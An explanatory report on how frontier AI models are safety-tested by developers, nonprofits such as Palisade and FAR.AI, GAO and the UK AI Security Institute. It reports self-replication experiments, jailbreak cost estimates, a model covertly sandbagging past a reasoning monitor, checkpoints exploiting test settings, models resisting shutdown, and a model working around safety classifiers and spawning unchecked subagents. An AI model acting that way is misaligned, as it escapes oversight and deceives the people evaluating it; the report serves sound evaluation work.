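The company that builds a frontier model does most of the testing, much of it before anyone else can use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. A developer's team tests versions of the model during training, compares the results with danger levels the company has defined, and reports to the people who decide on release. The company then publishes a system card.

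### From checkpoint to system card

Developers save checkpoints during training, and tests on these can give an early warning. On 7 August, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. The test results were only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. Early testing also matters because staff start using a model before the public does. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

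Checkpoints can expose faults in a test as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which a model gets five candidate proteins and has to work out which will bind to a target. Only one ever does, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model that. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some checkpoints had inferred it from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". The final version of Astra scored 0%. Picking one protein at random would give the right answer about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra handled the missing information more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test.

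Both companies also test helpful-only versions of their models, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, so refusals made little difference. Both scores were far below 0.75, the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of Critical capability.

Refusals made more difference on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI set the cut-off for three tests at roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and for the tacit-knowledge test at the experts' consensus score.

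| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, counting every refusal as a success moves Astra from below the 80% cut-off to above it. The two percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. This adjustment is generous, but leaving the refusals out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the cut-off. Astra therefore passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The company suspects that two of those three tests are saturated and says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

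At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The system card includes only a summary of that report, without details that could help attackers. Companies differ in how much they publish. The Fable 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages, and in *GPT 5.5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. Companies can also revise a card after release. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra card several times, once to correct medical scores from a misconfigured test.

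### What the levels mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, and a separate threshold for AI research. The two companies' levels for weapons are similar but not identical.

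| Concern | OpenAI's level | Astra | Anthropic's level | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | High: gives a novice meaningful help | Yes, as a precaution | CB-1: gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help | Yes |
| Novel weapons | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | No | CB-2: functionally replaces the rare experts whose scarcity limits this work | No |
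| AI research | High: in the 2025 framework, comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | No | Dramatic acceleration of research because of AI | No |

A model reaches the first weapons level, CB-1, if it helps an amateur repeat something that experts already know how to do. To reach the second, CB-2, it has to supply the expertise itself.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

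Astra's Critical rating is for cybersecurity. OpenAI had retired its old capture-the-flag tests because they were saturated, so it used newer benchmarks, attacks supervised by its own experts, and Irregular's results.

The benchmarks show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can't establish Astra's capability level on their own. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows skill, but it also partly reflects knowledge of old flaws. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known browser flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, recalled a different one, and used it to complete the attack. A newer internal test, Sandbox Bench, mostly avoids this problem because all but one of its flaws were unknown to the software's makers. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, while Sol broke one.

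The expert-led assessments are the strongest evidence, because OpenAI designed them to match the words "without human intervention" in its definition. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser. The experts noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

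The experts' check on the browser build kept OpenAI from basing part of its verdict on an easier target than it intended. Outsiders can't repeat the check because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while their makers repair the flaws. That is sensible, but readers have to trust the company about how well protected the targets were.

OpenAI did not, however, rate Astra High on self-improvement. One test contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), below the company's cut-off for High. Even a higher score would be incomplete evidence, because finding bugs is useful in research but doesn't involve choosing what to study.

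### Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 on biology mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, a model it had already assessed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the two models differed only modestly across the company's tests. Opus 5.5 also had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit how well it could substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

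The comparison saves work, and a model that shares another's disqualifying weaknesses probably belongs at the same level. But the new verdict can't be more reliable than the old one, and Anthropic had described its judgement of Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain. Also, if each new model is a little stronger than the last and the company compares it only with its predecessor, a model could cross the threshold without any single comparison looking alarming. Checking each model for specific weaknesses reduces this risk, because sooner or later a model will no longer have them.

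Anthropic found Opus 5.5 equal to Mythos 5.1 or slightly better at AI research, but far from able to replace its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. A brief speedup wouldn't count, nor would one caused by something else, such as more computing power or staff. METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025 doesn't contradict this finding, because it doesn't separate out AI's contribution to the improvement.

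Claude's effect on Anthropic's pace is hard to isolate, since nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without it. Anthropic relies partly on tests and partly on a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic had reached a similar verdict, and thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". The criticism of the saturated tests is fair, but experts' judgement of a colleague or a tool they use every day can still be good evidence, provided they would notice and report an unwelcome change.

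*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. Anthropic describes the external findings on AI research as consistent with its own, but METR (2026) states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Practice at other developers

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers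 could make up much of the shortfall by doing what their competitors already do.

Most of the twelve frameworks scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic's gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk. Eight, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, didn't mention such a role.

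These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A developer could test carefully but have a vague framework, or the reverse. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since then. The scores are most useful for showing how hard it is to hold companies to their commitments, because phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it almost impossible to establish that a company broke one.

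Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes between a model that helps a human attacker and one that attacks by itself, as Liu and colleagues do in their tests. It also sets alert thresholds below its danger levels, so the company has time to prepare before a model reaches those levels. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the public could start using the model, too late to inform its first users.

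Meta tested its Code World Model for cyber, chemical and biological risks before making it free to download, and published the results. It concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what already existed. This standard is weaker than a fixed threshold because, if every developer compares its model with those already available, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. Stelling and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in several frameworks and warned about this effect.

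xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Its framework from that August is unusually specific in places. For example, xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. An outsider can easily check whether xAI has met such a rule, but the rule permits a great deal of lying.

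None of the twelve frameworks came from a Chinese developer. Technical reports from Chinese companies have mostly covered how their models were built and how they scored on general benchmarks. Exceptions include DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model, which included tests of harmful answers and jailbreaks. These mainly test safeguards and don't show whether R1 could, for instance, carry out a cyberattack.

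Shanghai AI Laboratory fills part of this gap. Liu and colleagues tested thirteen models, including eight from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI. In capture-the-flag challenges, models solved many easy and intermediate problems but consistently failed the ones that required long planning. They also tended either to succeed on the first try or to get stuck after an error. Six of the eight Chinese models were already free to download, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Developers of downloadable models have more reason to test before release than developers of closed ones, because they can't withdraw or add filters to copies that other people already have.

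### What insiders can see

Internal teams can examine a model's training data. Anthropic reviewed the training data for Mythos 5.1 to look for lying, rule-breaking that earned higher rewards, and signs that the model was thinking about whoever would grade it. OpenAI knew when Astra's training data ended, so it could build a hacking test from security flaws disclosed after that date. Outside testers who find a suspiciously high score can usually only guess whether the model saw the answers during training.

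Developers' evaluation teams also have records of how staff use a model. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in a simulation, and Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, or started subagents without such checks. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At that rate, an outsider who ran 1,000 independent tests would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

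Evaluation results also depend on the time and computing power available. Astra's attack on the official browser came after 41 hours of work by up to 64 subagents. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. The AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of whether Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent, and OpenAI acknowledges in the card that limited time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis.

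### Setting, taking and marking the test

The developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and grades the result, and a result above the threshold can delay a product. There is evidence that companies don't always decide in their own favour. OpenAI gave Astra a rating that required stronger safeguards, even though Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But these decisions were public, and outsiders can't count the borderline cases that companies decided in their own favour.

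Developers can also change their thresholds. In the Astra card, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability. It set cut-offs for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls these cut-offs preliminary. OpenAI says it had begun replacing the tests before it started testing Astra, and it describes the faults in the old ones. Such faults are a good reason to change a test, since they can give false reassurance. Anthropic updated its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons in August 2026, a month before applying them to Opus 5.5. Changes like these would be easier to trust if companies set and published the new cut-offs before running the tests.

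Anthropic's index of research automation has a further problem, because the company's own Claude models do the rating. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also decided what counts as leading. The models might overrate or underrate Claude's contribution, and changing the rating model could move the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models, but readers can't tell how large the error might be. People outside the company could estimate it by rating a random sample of the same work.

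Even if the 26% is right, it is compatible with Anthropic's finding that research hasn't doubled in speed. Suppose the percentage refers to the time that the work would have taken people. If Claude's share now took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. For the overall speed to double, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast. Claude helps with much of that work too, so the index alone can't settle whether the company is close to the threshold.

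A verdict that a model falls below a threshold is unreliable if the model underperformed on purpose, so OpenAI tested whether it could detect this in Astra. When staff told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They then told it to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it underperformed on purpose in its real tests, but its low biology scores are less reassuring than the same scores would have been from Sol.

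Release schedules put pressure on all of this work. OpenAI announced the Critical verdict on 1 September and released Astra two days later, though it had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards three weeks apart. In February, thezvi had argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model but that the company's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

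The published tests may also cover a different setup from the one staff use. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that companies often run their strongest models internally with safeguards off and without much safety testing. Chan suspected that this had contributed to some of the incidents of summer 2026. Switching safeguards off is normal in a capability test, but a card that reports how well the public version refuses harmful requests is little evidence of how an internal version without those protections behaves. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and it paused work that didn't comply.

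## What can outsiders such as Palisade learn with public access alone?

An outsider can test a closed model as a paying customer, or download an open-weight model and run it on rented hardware. Neither requires the developer's permission, so the developer has no say over what the outsider tests or publishes. But customers get a closed model only after its release and with its safeguards on. This makes it harder to measure a dangerous capability but easier to find out whether the safeguards work.

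### Palisade Research

Palisade Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents, briefs policymakers and explains AI risks to the public. In a December 2025 appeal for donations, Palisade said it had enough money for about seven months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations up to about $1.1 million. Palisade planned to use the money to keep running through 2026 and hire research engineers and science communicators.

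Palisade's income comes from donors, so it doesn't have a private evaluator's usual reason to keep developers happy. But it asks for money from people who worry about catastrophic AI risks, and its appeal lists coverage by Time, the BBC and Fox News among the year's achievements. A reassuring result would probably attract less money and less coverage. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a good reason to read the research as well as the news coverage.

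In the earliest dated project on its website, from October 2023, Palisade Research undid the safety training of a downloadable Meta model for less than $200. Much of its later work is about hacking, where it can compare AI agents with people and track their progress. For example, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest hacking contests of 2025, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Palisade also runs a "honeypot", a set of fake vulnerable computers in ten countries, to look for AI agents among real attackers.

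Palisade chose self-replication as its next major topic for 2026. A model that can spread by itself would be much harder to shut down, and Palisade also noted that policymakers find this risk "concrete and legible". The second reason is unrelated to how likely the risk is, but it makes sense for an organisation that has a full-time presence in Washington and has briefed dozens of officials and members of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic had also dropped self-replication from the thresholds that trigger their safeguards, which left a gap to fill.

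### The self-replication study

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could take over another computer and set up a working language model there. Earlier studies had given the agent access to the second computer or tested the necessary skills separately. In this study, the agent had to do the whole job without human help. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments and published their code, prompts and records of the runs so others can check the results.

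The test had eight milestones. An agent had to find the target application, get login details, log in and gain full control of the machine. It then had to find the model's files, copy them across, start the software that runs the model, and get the copy to answer requests. A run counted as a success if the copy answered, whether or not it could go on to attack another machine.

The table shows the main results. Qwen is a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

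| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
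| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the researchers stopped the chain after the third copy.

That was one completed chain, and repeated tests suggest that most attempts would break off early. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, leaving out refusals. With one attempt at each, the chance of completing all three steps would be

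$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. A copy that could keep trying would do better.

### What the 81% measures

The widely reported figure of 81% for Opus 4.6 leaves out refused runs. This is reasonable for a test of ability, but it assumes that those runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. GPT-5.4's true success rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all 46 of its refused runs would have failed, to 71%, if they would all have succeeded. For Opus 4.6 the range is only 73% to 83%. A tester with a helpful-only version could have avoided most of this uncertainty, but developers don't sell one to ordinary customers.

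The lower rates measure how often the public versions completed the task when told to. They probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because the models refused inconsistently and the attacker could retry after a refusal.

Chance also affects the success rates. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%. The interval for Opus 4 is about 2% to 18%, so the improvement is clearly not due to chance. The milestones show where the improvement came from.

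| Share of non-refused runs that reached this milestone | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Model copied to the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Software started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

All three Claude models could break into the target almost every time, so the increase from 6% to 81% reflects better systems administration rather than better hacking. The newer models were better at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run. The choice of the last milestone also makes the progress look more sudden than it was. If starting the software had counted as success, Opus 4.5 would have scored 70%, and the jump to Opus 4.6 would have been much smaller.

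Breaking in was easy because each target had one simple, planted weakness and no defences. The prompt also named the machine to attack. In the real world, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search, which they didn't test, is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. As with AISI's undefended network, success here is only weak evidence about harder targets.

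The agents might also have done better with more elicitation. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of them it never started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying. The researchers attribute most failures after that handover to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of working memory. They hadn't tuned the harness for any of the open-weight models, so a better one might prevent some of these failures.

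The most important qualification is that only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them did so in 33% of non-refused runs. The Claude and GPT models' weights stay on their developers' servers, where a customer's agent can't reach them, so the researchers had these models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic and then find hardware that could run them. Air and colleagues included the closed models mainly to estimate what open-weight models might soon be able to do, and the results are useful for that.

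This also makes Qwen3.6-27B's tie with GPT-5.4, at 33% each, less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own, much smaller files. The two models also used different harnesses.

A simulator on Palisade's website shows how much the distinction between copying Qwen and copying oneself can matter. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets. A simple calculation gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, there is time for 16 rounds, and a success rate of 81% gives

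$$(1 + 0.81)^{16} \approx 13{,}000.$$

But the copies that Opus made in the experiment were copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded 19% of the time. At that rate, one copy would grow to

$$(1 + 0.19)^{16} \approx 16.$$

Palisade calls the simulator's result an upper limit and says that strong defences would stop most attempts immediately.

### Do striking demonstrations inform or mislead?

Palisade had already attracted wide attention in 2025 with experiments in which some models resisted being shut down, even after instructions to allow it. The self-replication study did too, but some of the coverage misreported whose weights the models had copied. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) begins with "AI chatbots copying themselves" and names several GPT and Claude models among those tested. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate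 Into Another Machine* names GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 and says the successful models copied their weights, without mentioning that these two had copied Qwen's.

Palisade is partly responsible for the mistaken impression that Futurism gave its readers. It says in the paper's abstract that the closed models replicated Qwen's weights, and The Decoder reported this correctly. But in the conclusion it repeats the rise from 6% to 81% without that qualification and ends by claiming that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical", so someone who skipped to the end would get the same mistaken impression.

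Security experts have objected more to the test conditions. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted by Futurism, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results would look far less scary with even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very noticeable. He still thinks the research has value and is probably the first of its kind. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also saw the research more as a step forward in hacking tools than as a case of an AI system breaking loose.

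Air and colleagues respond that large transfers are routine on servers that run AI models. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. This is a decent answer for servers with powerful AI hardware, which an agent needs to run a copy. It is weaker for a well-monitored network, which should notice an intruder much sooner than the median company. Palisade also argues that today's barriers won't last, because AI systems are rapidly getting better at hacking. Defences are improving too, so whether the barriers last depends on which improves faster.

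Palisade says it tested whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to do so on their own, since it told them to replicate. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to copy their weights without a direct instruction, but most of these used situations designed to provoke copying. They note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

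Palisade also concedes in its December appeal that research on model behaviour "mostly produces existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions but reveal little about when or why it does. It planned to vary prompts, environments and model versions more systematically. The self-replication study did this in part, using 22 versions of the prompt, four kinds of weakness and ten models.

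Showing that something is possible is still useful to someone who thought it wasn't, and repeating the test on successive models shows how fast they are improving. A policymaker could reasonably conclude from this study that criminals may soon build self-spreading malware around open-weight models, especially since the hardware for the smaller ones rents for only $1–2 an hour. The study gives much less support to the suggestion in some of the coverage that Claude could escape from Anthropic.

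### A comparison of safeguards

Having only public access limits outsiders less when they test safeguards, because attackers use the public version. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, compares four models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. It ran several hundred thousand prompts and tested every model under the same conditions.

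| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for every domain tested; $24 for cybersecurity alone |

Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, so a customer can't tell from system cards that one company's protections cost over 200 times as much to break as another's. The results can also help developers with weaker safeguards improve them. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use in their products.

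The dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit and assume an attacker who makes little effort. When an expert refined the attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. The $14,000 is the estimated minimum cost of finding a jailbreak by this method, and a different method might be cheaper. FAR.AI says its test doesn't certify any model as secure.

FAR.AI also argues that the ecosystem is only as secure as its weakest frontier model, since an attacker who meets a refusal will try another model. This is true if the weakest model is capable enough for what the attacker wants to do, but the leaderboard doesn't measure capability. A $24 jailbreak is much more worrying for a model that can find new flaws in browsers than for one that can only explain known ones. The leaderboard may also miss the weakest safeguards, because it leaves out open-weight models such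 as Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting AISI's simulated attacks.

### A covert test of four chatbots

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, published a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. GAO used paid accounts like any other customer and didn't tell the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The companies therefore couldn't prepare, and the investigators faced the same refusals, filters and account monitoring that a real attacker would.

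GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario with mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four chatbots' safeguards intervened, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO consulted experts and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". It withheld the methods and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

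One success per chatbot is enough to show that a determined user could get past the safeguards of all four, but not to estimate how often this would happen or to say which chatbot is safest. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons. The report also hides the names, so readers can't tell which company has the most work to do. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more useful for that.

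Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline, so the test couldn't measure uplift. The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience, and nobody tried to make the same plans without a chatbot. This is a serious limitation, since similar numbers of people completed the core tasks with AI and with the internet alone in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. Some of the chatbots' output, including maps, was also wrong.

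OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. OpenAI had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and replayed the requests behind them with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This is some evidence of progress, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified it, and replaying old requests is an easy test because the investigators had found those requests by seeing what worked on an older model. If they had been talking to Astra, they would have tried something else when it refused.

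The delay between testing and publication is another weakness. GAO tested the chatbots in the spring, and Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. By the time the report came out in November, all four companies said they had improved their safeguards. GAO's result shows that the safeguards were inadequate in spring 2026, but not whether they still are.

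### What public access cannot reveal

A customer sees only part of how a company responds to misuse. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after GAO's testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. An outsider also can't tell whether a filter flagged a conversation or whether an employee read it. So if a real attacker used a jailbreak that appeared to succeed in testing, the company might ban them or call the police, or it might never notice.

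Customers also have little evidence of why a closed model failed a task. They usually can't read its full reasoning, so they may miss signs that it recognised the test or held back on purpose. They also can't examine its internal activity or search its training data for the test's answers. Palisade Research would like developers to give outside researchers more of this access.

Outsiders can learn much more from open-weight models, because they can read the models' reasoning, alter their internal activity, and train them further to remove refusals. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so researchers can study fairly advanced systems. But findings about one model's motives may not apply to another, because developers train their models differently.

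Outsiders with public access also test a model too late to influence its release, although their findings can affect its later safeguards or the next model. And they can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

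## What do government institutes add?

A government institute can often test a model before its release and with its safeguards switched off, which a paying customer can't do. It can also use secret intelligence about attackers, spend public money on tests that few others would fund, and run the same test on competing companies' models. But in Britain and the United States, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

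### What a state can bring

Secret intelligence helps evaluators choose realistic tests, because the most detailed accounts of how attackers work are often classified. CAISI, the American center, says its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks.

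According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the NCSC helped review the security design of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. It is AISI's hardest hacking test so far. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain control of the research division's Windows systems. Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network, Zero Energy has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

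| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record also leaves out any runs it didn't complete.

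Government agencies could issue official advice based on the results, which a private company with a similar test could not have done. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

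Tests like this are expensive. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't need developers as customers.

A government institute can also get unreleased models from competing companies that wouldn't give them to one another. In spring 2026, AISI ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same 95 short cyber tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the first two is probably too small to mean much, but both were well ahead of the others.

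### The AI Security Institute

AISI's mandate is narrower than its original name, the AI Safety Institute, might suggest. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed its subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and ways that AI could undermine human control. When he renamed the institute in February 2025, he said that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. AISI has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026.

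AISI is not a regulator and can't make a company hand over a model, fix a weakness or delay a release. Companies cooperate partly because they get useful results back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, which gives developers a chance to fix them before the public can exploit them.

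Much of AISI's software is free. Its best-known tool, Inspect, came out in 2024 and handles the parts of running an evaluation, including the prompts, the model's tools and the grading. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. AISI has since released Inspect Scout and Transect, which help evaluators search and understand the long records that AI agents produce. Shared software makes it easier to repeat another team's test and removes one reason that scores differ, though a fault in a popular tool could affect many results.

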